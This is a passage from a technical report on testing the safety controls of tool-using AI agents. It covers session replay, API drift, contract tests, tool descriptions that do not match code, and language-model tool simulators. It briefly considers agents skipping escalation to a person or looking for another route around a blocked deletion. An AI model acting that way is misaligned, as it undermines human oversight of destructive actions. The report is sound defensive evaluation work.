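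If each call has the same probability *p* of matching the recording, given that all earlier calls matched, a run of *n* calls stays within the recording with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.98, about 82% of 10-call runs finish without a miss, but only 36% of 50-call runs and 2% of 200-call runs do. To keep 90% of 50-call runs within the recording, *p* would need to be about 0.998.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent and equally likely in every task, which is probably too pessimistic. If calls always match the recording in half the tasks and match 96% of the time in the other half, the average match rate is still 98% at the start of a run, but about 56% of 50-call runs stay within the recording.

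On the other hand, 98% may be too high. Khatchadourian ran agents repeatedly on invented financial tasks and compared the order in which they called tools. In the data-operations tasks, all three runs used the same order in 26% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with Claude Opus 4. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, used the same order in all eight runs in 94% of cases. This isn't a fair comparison of models, because the Claude models are old and ran at their default randomness, while Qwen ran with randomness turned down. The study also didn't compare the arguments passed to the tools, and including them would lower all three figures.

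In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Claude Sonnet 4 examined a record with a negative trade price in three runs and chose to quarantine it each time. In the first run it also called a tool that escalates the problem to a person, but in the other two it didn't. A tester who had recorded only one of the other runs would have no response for the escalation call, which is the call a test of human oversight most needs.

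If testers discard the runs in which the agent departs from the recording, they keep only those in which it behaved as it had before. Safety tests are mostly meant to examine the discarded runs.

### What happens when the control works

A control that blocks or alters a call is enough to make the run diverge from the recording. Suppose the tester recorded the mail agent making forty deletions with no approval step. In the replay, the new approval step holds the first deletion and the worker rejects it. The model might then ask a question or archive the message, but the recording contains neither call. If the approval step were broken and let the deletions through, every call could match the recording.

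The share of calls that match the recording can be highest when the control fails. A harness that treats any unmatched call as a test failure will wrongly report that a working control failed. If the harness returns the nearest recorded success instead, the test won't show how the agent reacted to being refused. Recording another session with the control switched on helps, but it captures only one reaction.

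Chawla and Koul show that replaying a full recording can also hide the effect of a guard inside a tool. They use six small incidents, including an oversized refund and the deletion of a production file, each with an unguarded and a guarded version of the tool. When they replayed every call, the harness returned the recorded unsafe result without running the tool, so both versions failed the test. They then replayed only the first model call and ran the tool and the next model call live. In all six incidents, the unguarded tool failed this test and the guarded one passed.

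They also made 192 small changes, called mutants, to the guarded tools. Full replay detected none of them, and running the tool live detected 51. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led the guard to the same decision. For example, a recorded order far above a spending cap can't expose a guard that is wrong exactly at the cap. The remaining 31 changed only details that the test ignores, such as a status label. None of the mutants missed by the live run let the recorded unsafe action through.

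The incidents are tiny, the models are simulated, and the same people wrote the guards and the tests. The results are good evidence that a test can't evaluate a guard unless the guard runs, but they don't give a detection rate for real agents. Chawla and Koul advise running a destructive tool in a sandbox, so a tester still has to judge how closely that sandbox resembles the real backend.

### Inferring the missing responses

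Software engineers have also tried to answer requests that a recording doesn't contain, using a method called service virtualisation. *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (Versteeg, Grundy and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that needs no knowledge of the service's message format. It groups recorded exchanges with similar responses, which roughly sorts them by operation. It then lines up the requests in each group and builds a pattern, with wildcards where the characters vary. When a new request arrives, it finds the closest pattern, takes a typical response from that group and copies in details such as the request number.

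The researchers tested this on traffic from four systems, holding back a tenth of the exchanges at a time and using the rest to answer the held-back requests. Replay that required an exact match gave a valid response to between 0.5% and 50% of requests, depending on the system. In the system that reached 50%, all the valid responses were identical acknowledgement messages. The inferred patterns gave valid responses to more than 99% of requests in all four systems.

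"Valid" is a low standard, however. A valid response must have the right format and belong to the right kind of operation, but its contents can be wrong. In an example from *From Network Traces to System Responses* (Du, Versteeg and colleagues, 2015), a search for Miao Du may return Menka Du and still count as valid. The researchers say they care more about getting the operation right than the contents, so their matching gives more weight to the stable parts of a message. That suits a test of whether a program can keep running. It is often the wrong priority for testing a safety control, because a harmless deletion and a harmful one are the same operation and differ only in what they delete.

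The program can come close to getting even the operation wrong. In a worked example, a request to add a person named Durand was at a distance of 0.068 from the pattern for adding and 0.0715 from the pattern for searching. The program chose correctly, but a request to write data nearly received the response to a search.

### Stored responses in agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks use a similar technique. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OASIS, a safety benchmark with 435 tasks and 53 simulated tools. Its creators generated a set of outputs for each task in advance and refined them by hand. During a run, the sandbox loads the outputs by task number and picks one by matching the agent's query. OASIS therefore has the same coverage problem as a recording, and its responses never came from a real backend.

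The limits of recorded sessions matter more for some measurements than for others. Ma and colleagues report that agents mostly decide whether a task is safe before they start it. An agent that refuses before its first call hasn't seen any stored responses, so the refusal rate is fairly robust to errors in them. The benchmark also scores the severity of a failure as the share of harmful steps in a prepared plan that the agent carries out. That score depends much more on the agent staying near the plan, and harm done by another route doesn't raise it.

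The conclusion that agents rarely reconsider partway through also depends on the stored outputs. A real payment service might return a fraud warning that makes an agent stop. If nobody included that warning in the stored outputs, the benchmark can't show whether the agent would have stopped.

### How quickly recordings go stale

A recording that is complete when the tester makes it can be wrong a few months later. The most direct estimate comes from *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), an interview study with 17 practitioners. Apart from bug fixes and migrations, they introduce breaking changes (changes that can stop existing clients from working) only once every three to six months. At that rate, an API will have had two to four breaking changes by the time a recording of it is a year old. If the changes are evenly spaced and the tester records at a random moment, the first comes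 six weeks to three months after the recording, on average.

Many breaking API changes won't affect the recorded calls. In *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020), the median breaking release affected only about five to ten operations. But these changes often come without warning, as 87.3% of 251 breaking releases followed a version that marked nothing as due for removal. The data is from 2019, and most of the services belonged to Microsoft's Azure.

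Servers built for agents may change faster. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. At that net loss of about 3% a week, the number of working servers would halve in roughly 23 weeks. This figure measures whether a server responds at all, so it is weak evidence of how often responses change. In a separate set of published servers, 54.6% of the original tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version.

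Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that recordings stay accurate for months rather than years. It seems sensible to distrust a recording of an outside service after about three months unless somebody has repeated the calls.

Version numbers are a poor guide to when a session needs to be re-recorded. By convention, only a major release, such as 2.0 after 1.9, may break existing clients. Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, compared successive versions of 3,075 web services and found breaking changes in about half of the minor and patch releases. The most common was a change in the type of a value in the response. Replay can't detect this, because the request still matches and the harness returns the old response.

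Tool changes can also matter when they don't break old calls. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 565 pairs of successive MCP server releases and found 1,197 changes to tools' inputs, of which 580 left every old call valid. In one of these, a tool for running commands gained an argument that selects the shell. An old session would still replay, but a control that checks commands written for one shell would no longer determine what can run. The sample isn't representative of all MCP servers, and a few servers in it account for many of the changes.

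The same call can also have different effects in different versions of a server. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a request to create a repository, with only a name specified, creates a public one in version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server and a private one in version 1.4. If a tester records a session on 1.4 and the company later goes back to 1.3 because of an unrelated bug, a privacy test based on the recording will still pass while the agent publishes the company's code. Storing the server's version with the recording would at least reveal the mismatch.

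### Which gaps better recordings can close

The missed failures fall into six classes, and better recordings fully repair only one of them.

| Missed failure | Example for the mail agent | What better recordings can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen paths | It archives mail after a refusal | Reduce the gap, with many runs and the control both on and off |
| Drift | Deletion starts to need a new permission | Repair it until the next change |
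| State carried between calls | It searches again after a deletion | Cover only the recorded order of calls |
| Expired credentials | Its token runs out halfway through | Supply the error, but not check the token |
| Timing and concurrency | The worker presses stop during a deletion | Add delays, but not work in progress |
| Errors absent from the session | Gmail limits its requests | Repair it, if somebody records each error |

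State is difficult to handle because the same request can need a different response later. Versteeg and colleagues ignore state and say this is often good enough, provided that the test doesn't contain two equivalent requests with different correct answers. Searching a mailbox before and after a deletion fails that condition. Replaying responses by position works if the agent repeats the recorded order, but if it deletes a different message, the test needs a backend that tracks what is in the mailbox.

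A tester can record the error that Gmail returns for an expired token and insert it at any point in a replayed session. This shows how the agent reacts to the error, but not when Gmail would have rejected the token, because the replay never checks it.

Replay is also usually too fast. In Versteeg and colleagues' study, the inferred responses took about 3 milliseconds, while the real mainframe system took 518. A tester can add the missing delay, but as with Azurite, a stop command would still have no unfinished deletion to interrupt. Concurrency causes other problems. Chronicle doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel. At a car rental company that tried service virtualisation, the real service sometimes sent requests of its own. The replay never sent any, so the system under test waited for one and hung.

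Errors missing from recordings are the easiest gap to close. A tester can trigger a rate limit or a refused permission on a test account, then record the response and replay it. The replay tool also has to deliver the response as an error. Chronicle doesn't yet do this for exceptions, so testers can't use a recorded exception to test how the control handles the failure.

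## What does contract testing leave unchecked?

When a real service changes, recordings and emulators of it become inaccurate without raising an error. Contract tests are a low-effort way to detect such changes, by checking that the service still accepts the requests and returns the responses its client relies on. But they compare messages, and many safety controls depend on what happens to the data after a message arrives.

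### How a consumer-driven contract works

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product-search service used by a marketing application and a reseller's website. Each search result has a field showing whether the product is in stock, which the service fills in through a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system. Neither client uses that field, but both reject any result that doesn't match the full published format, so the service's owners can't remove the field without breaking both clients.

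Robinson proposes that the developers of each client (the consumer) tell the service's owners (the provider) which parts of the response the client uses. The provider turns these expectations into tests and can then safely change everything else.

Pact, an open-source tool, automates this in five steps.

1. The client's developers write down a request and the parts of the response that the client needs.
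2. They run the client against a mock provider, which checks the request and returns the expected response. The test passes if the client sends the right request and handles the response correctly.
3. Pact saves each request and expected response in a contract file.
4. The provider's team runs the file against its real code. Pact sends each request and checks that the actual response contains at least what the client needs.
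5. If something is missing, verification fails and the provider's team can hold back the release.

Some requests only make sense if certain data already exists, such as a user who can log in. The contract names this starting point, called a provider state, and the provider's team writes the code that sets it up.

### What contracts catch early

Contract tests catch three kinds of problems before release, without running the two systems together: bugs in the client, misunderstandings about the provider's calls, and breaking changes by the provider. Any of these can disable a safety control. Suppose the mail agent's approval screen reads the sender's address from a field called "from". If the provider renames the field "sender", the worker has to approve deletions without seeing who sent the messages. A contract that includes the field would catch the change.

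Faults of this kind occur in agent tools. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counts 16 issues in which developers declared or registered a tool incorrectly, and 7 in which the data formats of the tool and the server did not match. Compilers miss many such faults. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) points out that a server can compile and start normally and still break the protocol's rules once it is running.

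Contract tests could also have caught most of the 98 emulator discrepancies that Mazhar and colleagues found, because all but 7 changed the response. But the tester would have needed to include the right call with the right parameter values, and to compare error messages as well as status codes.

### A contract for deleting a message

Suppose the mail agent works with a company's own mail service, and the team that runs the service agrees to use Pact. The contract for deleting a message might look like this:

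```
Given   message 123 is in the inbox
When    DELETE /messages/123
Then    status 200, body {}

Given   there is no message 999
When    DELETE /messages/999
Then    status 404, body {"error": "<any string>"}
```

Contract tests deliberately check error text only loosely. Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests* advises developers to test how a request fails but not why, because a contract that fixes every rule would stop the provider from making harmless changes.

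A mail service could satisfy this contract and still defeat the agent's controls in at least three ways.

- **Delete removes the whole thread.** The worker approves the deletion of one message and loses the entire conversation. The test has no other messages in the thread, so nothing else can disappear.
- **Delete bypasses the bin.** The response is the same, but the undo control has nothing to restore.
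- **Delete runs twice after a retry.** The first request times out, so the agent's software sends another. The service carries out the first one late, and the worker notices and restores the message. Then the service gets to the second request and deletes the message again.

Adding an entry which says that a request for message 123 in the bin should succeed, given that the message has been deleted, probably wouldn't catch the missing bin. The provider's own set-up code creates the starting state, probably by putting a message straight into the bin. The entry would show that the service can return a message from the bin, but not that deleting a message puts it there.

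Pact tests each interaction independently. For example, developers write one test for creating a user and another for logging in as a user who already exists. This makes the tests more reliable, but it doesn't test the connection between the two calls, and an undo control depends on that kind of connection.

Pact's documentation says, "A contract test does not check for side effects," and leaves them to the provider's own functional tests. But those tests check for the behavior the provider intended. If the provider meant deletion to be permanent, they will pass even when the agent's developer wrongly believes that deleted items go to a bin.

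### Running one suite on the fake and the real service

A related practice can check effects as well as messages. Abseil's *Test Doubles*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, recommends testing with fakes. These are lightweight working versions of a component, and they include what this report calls emulators. Engineers run the same tests on both the fake and the real implementation. For any input, the fake should return the same output and make the same changes to stored data as the real implementation.

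For the mail agent, such a suite could create a thread of three messages, delete one, and check that the other two are still there. It could then look for the deleted message in the bin, restore it, and compare it with the original. On the real service, this test would expose the thread problem and the missing bin. The retry problem is harder to find, because the test would have to cause a time-out at the right moment.

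According to the chapter, a fake need not match the real service's speed, and engineers should use the real implementation when they need to test speed. They would need to test it for a stop command.

It also says that the team that owns the real implementation should write and maintain the fake, since the fake has to change whenever the real code does. That works well inside one company, but a developer who writes a fake Gmail has to maintain it alone and run the shared suite on a test account.

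The chapter also recommends that a fake raise an error when a test uses an unsupported feature, so that the engineer knows to use something else. But in an agent test, the model may read that error and give up, as with an unmatched call in a replay, so the harness should end the run and mark it invalid.

### Three kinds of assertion

An assertion is a condition that must hold for a test to pass. Tests of agent tools can include three kinds of assertion, each providing evidence for a different claim.

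| Assertion | Example for the mail agent | Where to check | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call was or was not made | No delete request before approval | The mock's record of calls | Calls by another route |
| The response has the right form | Delete returns 200 and an empty object | A contract test | Changes to the mailbox |
| The intended effect occurred | Only the approved message is in the bin | The backend's stored data | Data that the test doesn't read |

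For an approval step, checking the calls matters most, because a delete request that never leaves the harness can't delete anything. The check has to cover "batchDelete" and every other tool that can remove mail. For an undo control, the test has to check that the message comes back, because a correct restore request can still fail.

Zhu, Terragni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests*, ran 4,652 tests that used mocks, taken from 11 large open-source Java projects. Of these tests, 41% contained at least one mock assertion, which checks whether the program called the mock, how often and with what arguments. The programs made 40,639 distinct calls to mocks, but developers checked only 3,621 of them (9%). The share checked ranged from 5% to 21% across the projects.

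Many of the unchecked calls only read information, so leaving them unchecked is less careless than it sounds. In the study's samples, 46% of the methods that developers checked used files, networks, databases or other external resources, compared with 9% of the methods they didn't check. Scaled up to all 4,628 methods in the study, this means about 800 use external resources, and developers never checked roughly 300 of them. Some of those only write logs, but that is still a large gap for calls that can have lasting effects.

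Zhu and colleagues also tested how useful the checks are by introducing faults into the programs. In 240 tests that had both mock assertions and ordinary assertions about results, the mock assertions caught 1,557 faults, and the ordinary assertions missed half of those. In one case, a fault made Hadoop, a data-processing system, send the wrong reason for a failed login. The message went straight to the user, so only the check on the outgoing call caught it. These findings are a good reason to record and check an agent's calls. However, the researchers put every fault in the code that makes the calls, so the results don't cover backends that mishandle a correct call.

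Developers also rarely check a call when they have scripted its return value. They checked 4% of such calls, compared with 17% of calls without a scripted return value. Agent testers need to check such calls, because a mocked tool nearly always has to return something for the model to read.

It makes more sense to forbid the harmful calls and leave the order of the others open than to check every call. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study of a test generator that checked every call, in which 31% of the generated tests raised false alarms. Agents vary the order of their calls, so a test that demands an exact sequence would raise more false alarms.

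### Providers that will not run the contract

Google is unlikely to hold back a Gmail release because one customer's contract failed. Robinson limits the method to a single enterprise or a closed community of services, where providers and consumers can agree on how to exchange contracts. Pact also advises against using its tool for public services whose provider can't identify each client. Testers of such a service can usually load data only through the interface under test. For example, they have to create a message through Gmail before they can check its delete call.

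Alternatively, the client's team can run the checks itself. *Contract Test* (2011), an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, recommends regularly comparing the mock's responses with those of the external service, preferably using a test instance of the service. A daily comparison is often sufficient, because the schedule should depend on when the service changes rather than when the client does.

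These checks can warn the client's team only after the provider has released a change. With a daily check, the new behaviour may have been live for nearly a day. The article adds that a failure needn't stop the client's own build, as long as someone updates the mock. That is too lenient for a safety control, because if the delete call has changed, the control's earlier passes are no longer valid and someone has to rerun the tests on a corrected mock.

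Pact tests only the behaviour that clients use, so the provider is free to change the rest. This works for a program that makes a fixed set of calls, but an agent may use any tool it has, which makes its contract harder to keep small.

Contract testing also assumes that clients ignore any part of a response they don't need, so the provider can add fields without breaking anything. A language model usually reads the whole response. If the mail service added the sentence "Deleted messages cannot be restored", the contract would still pass, but the agent might become more cautious or look for another way to clear the inbox. Testers should compare the complete response and rerun the agent's safety tests when its wording changes.

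### Tool descriptions that don't match the code

An agent relies on tools' descriptions as well as their responses. With MCP servers, the model chooses between tools by reading their names, input schemas and plain-language descriptions. Validating against a schema can confirm that a message ID is text, but not that the description "moves the message to the bin" is true.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with the relevant code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They used one prompt to check whether the two were consistent, another to check whether they were inconsistent, and a third to settle disagreements. The system found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

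The true rate is probably somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 tools that the system had judged inconsistent and found 8 errors, then checked 200 that it had judged consistent and found 5. The consistent group was about eight times as large, so its error rate has more effect on the total. Applying both error rates to the full set gives about 2,200 mismatches, or 13% of the tools that had descriptions. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the five missed cases.

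About three-quarters of the mismatches concerned what the tool does. The most common kind, at 35% of all mismatches, was a description that overstated what the code does. Many of these mismatches would only make a task fail. Another 25% were undeclared side effects, as when a tool saves a file and also changes the file's permissions.

The most worrying example for safety testing is a tool that submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order immediately. A contract test would pass because the request and response both have the right form. If a tester built a mock from the description, the mock would probably include the prompt that the real tool lacks, and the safety test would falsely pass. A tester would have to read the code or run the real tool on a test account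 to find the problem.

Inaccurate descriptions can also mislead a guardrail. Another tool in the study is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. A guardrail that uses descriptions to decide which tools send data out will let confidential files through. Testers can check the description by running the tool in a container and recording its network traffic.

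The study covers only servers written in Python, and its system never ran the tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) collected more than 10,000 MCP servers and counted 3,221 in Python and 4,464 written wholly or partly in TypeScript. The rate across all servers could therefore be quite different.

### MCP's own conformance tests

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has an official conformance suite, which checks whether software follows the protocol, and says that each official SDK runs it. The suite doesn't check whether a tool behaves as described. A server could pass every test and still offer a "delete" tool that empties the mailbox, because its messages would be valid. *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, an MCP proposal about how the specification should change, requires tests for observable behaviour such as message headers, the opening and closing of connections, and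 login redirects, but exempts security recommendations for hardening an implementation.

The suite also misses violations of the protocol itself. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) compared the specification with the official Python and TypeScript SDKs. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite and all the required checks in an independent one. The researchers still confirmed 13 cases in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK where the code didn't enforce a rule in the specification. The SDKs' developers reproduced them.

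Most of the gaps were missing format checks, which let through errors such as a malformed web address. A few could matter more to a safety control. Both SDKs lacked a mandatory check before a certain action, and the TypeScript SDK also failed to enforce a mandatory authorisation rule. The researchers are withholding the details until the developers have fixed the faults.

Sun and colleagues say the two suites mostly send valid messages, so they seldom test whether software rejects invalid ones. Even when a tester writes an invalid message, a client built with the same SDK may block it before it reaches the server. The researchers avoided this by sending raw web requests to 32 public TypeScript servers. All 32 accepted malformed addresses in the information a client sends when it connects.

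The servers were stricter about requests to read a resource, such as a file. Of the 21 that supported these requests, 15 rejected a malformed address, 5 tried to look it up and 1 accepted it. Only some servers, therefore, add checks that their SDK lacks. Guardrail developers can't assume that the SDK has removed malformed input, so they should test the guardrail with raw requests as well as with the SDK's client.

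## How accurate are language models that simulate tools?

Emulators, recordings and contract tests depend on someone having worked out or captured how a service behaves. A model-simulated tool needs little more than a description, because a language model fills in the rest from what it has learned about mail servers, banks and calendars. The responses usually look right, but the simulated data behind them, such as the contents of a mailbox, may still be wrong. Most published accuracy figures don't measure whether that data is correct.

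### ToolEmu and the 68.8% figure

The approach goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools from 36 toolkits by writing a response to every call the agent made. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) reuses the framework and lists some of the systems it simulates, including bank accounts, health records, smart locks and traffic control. The 144 test cases give the agent harmless but vague instructions. For example, a user asks the agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith, and it might pick the wrong person.

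A language model then also judged each run and flagged the failures. People who reviewed flagged failures accepted 68.8% of them as realistic. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites this figure as validation of the automatic evaluator.

In their survey of safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues mistakenly describe the other 31.2% as a false positive rate. The figure is a share of *flagged* runs, whereas a false positive rate is the share of *safe* runs that the test flags. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many runs were safe.

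Suppose ToolEmu flags 250 of 1,000 runs, and people accept 172 of them (68.8%). The table shows two worlds in which this could happen.

| | 200 runs truly dangerous | 400 runs truly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and realistic | 172 | 172 |
| Flagged but unrealistic | 78 | 78 |
| Dangerous but not flagged | 28 | 228 |
| False-positive rate | 78 of 800 (10%) | 78 of 600 (13%) |
| Share of dangerous runs missed | 14% | 57% |

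The reviewers would report 68.8% in both worlds, even though the test misses four times as large a share of dangerous runs in one as in the other. To measure the misses, they would have to review runs ToolEmu did not flag and check them against real tools.

The same problem affects ToolEmu's best-known result, that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. Multiplying by 0.688 to remove the unrealistic failures gives about 16%, but this doesn't add back the failures ToolEmu missed. ToolEmu also has an adversarial emulator, which sets up the simulated environment to make failures more likely. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it makes the failure rate a poor estimate of how often they occur.

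*Gecko* (2026) simulates tools so that agents can correct their calls before making them for real. It reports the kind of rates ToolEmu lacks, but for task success rather than safety. A language model judged whether the agent had completed its task in runs with real tools and in runs with simulated ones. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, so simulation made it reject more successful runs. It missed 12.5% of failures in both settings.

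### Scoring the response and the stored data separately

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested the simulating models directly on 400 tool calls from 167 small programmed environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service. For each call, the researchers gave a model the data currently stored, the call and the tool's source code. The model had to write the tool's response and list every change to the stored data. The researchers had already run the real code, so they could check both answers without using another model to judge them.

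This task is easier than simulating Gmail, where the simulator has neither the source code nor the complete mailbox. The test also checks each call separately, so an early mistake can't affect later answers. But the scoring is strict, since a response counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, and the stored data counts only if all of it is right.

| Model | State correct, nothing changes | Response exact, data changes | State correct, data changes | The same with reasoning on |
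|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 68.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 64.3% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 75.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 72.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 12.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 81.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that always answered "no changes" would score 100% there. On calls that did change something, every model got the stored data right less than a quarter of the time.

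The main results come from models answering without extended reasoning, and an appendix repeats the test with it. Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's state score but barely changed the other models' scores. Gemini's share of exact responses rose from 72.7% to 86.3%, while its state score rose by just over one point, so reasoning made its simulation more convincing with little gain in accuracy. Newer models may do better.

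#### Errors that nobody sees

A state error is most dangerous when the response is right, because neither the agent nor a tester reading the transcript has reason to suspect a problem. For calls that make three or more changes, Liu and colleagues report that 50–64% of the state errors by four models (DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini) came with exactly the expected response.

Judging by the paper's tables, the true share of state errors that came with an exact response is probably higher. GLM-5 gave the exact response to 198 of the 250 calls in this group but got the state right on only 42. Even if all 42 were among the 198, the other 156 exact responses came with a wrong state, or 75% of its 208 state errors. The same calculation gives at least 61% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek and 69% for GPT-5.4. The published range fits better as a share of all such calls, including the ones the models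 got right.

Claude and MiniMax look much better on this measure because they often left out the wrapper around a message. For example, they returned "Security not found" where the tool returns a structured error containing those words. Such a response fails the exact match regardless of the state. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may be safer simulators because a monitor can at least catch the mismatch.

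#### How much the strict scoring matters

Some of the state errors are trivial. In one login example, Qwen identified all five fields that had to change and got four values right, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off. No model could have predicted the exact time, and the error would matter in few safety tests.

For the six models with a breakdown, 23–28% of the state errors on calls with three or more changes include timestamps or other values generated at run time. Counting all of these as correct, including any that were also wrong in other ways, would raise the share of correct states on these calls to 30–42%. Exact matching may also count a few other harmless differences as errors, but it doesn't explain the low accuracy.

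The results by number of changes per call are harder to interpret. State accuracy was 36–72% for calls with one change and 0–4% for calls with five, a drop the researchers call a cliff, but it rose again for several models at seven changes. Some of the groups with more changes held only four to six calls, so one call could move a score by about 20 points. Some calls with many changes are also easy, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, where all ten changes follow one pattern.

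Liu and colleagues later ran a larger test with 100 calls for each number of changes. State accuracy was 53–81% with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five, and it again rose slightly at seven. So the drop is real, but the number of changes only roughly predicts difficulty.

Training helps somewhat. A small model the researchers trained for this job got the state right on 45.3% of the original calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven. With five changes, it was right on 2%.

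### Missing records and invented rules

For safety testing, the kind of mistake matters as much as the rate. On calls with three or more changes, 68–79% of the state errors involving a record that should have been added were cases where the model left the record out. One such call returns a piece of borrowed equipment, and the tool also writes a log entry of the kind an audit control depends on. Five of the models omitted the entry, and GPT-5.4 included it but gave it the wrong key.

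Models also apply rules that the real tool doesn't have. In another example, a call submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and the real tool accepted them all. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for having invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is an ordinary latitude. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates sent within a minute of each other, though they were more than eleven days apart.

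An invented refusal can cause a false pass, as with the firewall that an emulator couldn't delete. If the simulator invents a retention policy for a mailbox and rejects the agent's harmful deletion, the control appears to have blocked it. Repeating the call with the control switched off reveals the error only if the simulator invents the same policy again.

Taking the majority answer from several models may not correct these errors well, because the models tend to share assumptions about how software behaves. In the equipment example, four models gave the item the same plausible status, which appears nowhere in the tool's code.

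### Keeping track over a whole run

In ordinary use, the simulator has to work out the current state of the data from the conversation, which contains the simulator's own earlier mistakes. It isn't given a correct copy of the data before each call.

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, built a simulator at Apple for 1,062 invented tools. It reads the tool's specification, the user's task and the earlier calls to the same application. Code checks the format of each response, and a model checks the responses against the history and returns any that need correcting.

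Language models that simulate tools can be impressively accurate. In one run, an agent removes the two items costing more than $20 from a food-delivery cart. The simulator had made up the cart moments earlier, yet every total afterwards is correct to the cent, including the delivery fee and tax.

Another language model reviewed 26,716 simulated responses and judged 96.0% of them valid. Most of these responses didn't depend on anything earlier in the run, so the researchers also picked out 469 reads whose correct answer depended on an earlier write. Of those, 88.7% were valid. If an agent makes five such reads in a run and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 55%.

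These results don't show that this simulator is four times as accurate as the models in *EnvSimBench*. The reviewing model saw no hidden data and, because these tools have no real backend, could check only whether the responses agreed with the specification and with each other. A real delivery app might add a surcharge when the cart falls below a minimum order, but a simulator that has no information about the surcharge can omit it and still be perfectly consistent. The sample also came only from runs in which the agent had succeeded.

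Some simulators aren't designed to keep their responses consistent. Lee and colleagues describe one, SynthAgent, that stores a fixed response for each call within a task. If the agent lists its messages, deletes one and lists them again, the deleted message still appears. Their own design can also be inconsistent, though less so, because it leaves out calls to other applications when simulating each one. If the agent copies an attachment from its mail to cloud storage, the simulated storage service has no record of where the file came from.

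*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) identifies invented records as the main failure when a simulator works from its prompt alone. It proposes keeping an explicit record of the simulated world, where a fact may be added only if it was in the starting scenario or if a tool with permission to write created it. Across 49,331 conversations, this system scored 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented facts. It should stop the simulator from inventing an account. But a prompted model still maintains the record, so it could leave out a log entry, as the models in *EnvSimBench* did, and every later response would be consistent with that mistake.

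### OpenAI's simulator for coding agents

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes the most elaborate attempt at realism. The researchers started with about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. They replayed each run up to the last user message, then had a newer model continue it while GPT-5.4 simulated that model's tools.

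They gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original run.** A repeated call can get its original result, and a similar call something close to it. This also reproduces real faults, such as a service that was briefly unavailable.
- **A matching copy of the codebase.** The simulator can run commands in a container holding the files as they were at the time, provided that the commands need no network or other outside state.
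- **A database of past calls.** The simulator can look up how a tool's responses normally look.
- **Read-only access to services.** It can look up what a network request would probably have returned.

A second copy of GPT-5.4 acted as a discriminator. It saw the shared beginning of a run followed by two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The researchers improved the prompts for the simulator and the discriminator in turn over eight rounds. Without the aids, the discriminator mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

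Most of this large improvement seems to come from giving the model less to make up. Commands that the simulator runs in the copied codebase really execute and change the files. Those parts of the simulation are probably correct as well as realistic, but the discriminator test doesn't score them separately.

These aids are least useful in the situations that matter most for a safety test. The original run helps less once the new model takes a different path, as the researchers acknowledge, and a control that blocks a call is likely to change the model's path. Read-only access also doesn't reflect simulated changes. If the agent closes a ticket in a simulated call and then looks it up, the real service will still show the ticket as open, so the simulator has to remember the change and correct the real answer.

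*Firefly* (2026) also grounds its simulator in stored calls to real services, and 78.9% of the responses its agents received were exact copies of real ones. If a call differs too much from every stored call, the simulator returns an error. This minimizes how much the simulator makes up, but as with recordings, an agent can look safer than it is because no response to its harmful call was stored.

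### Having a model write the tool as code

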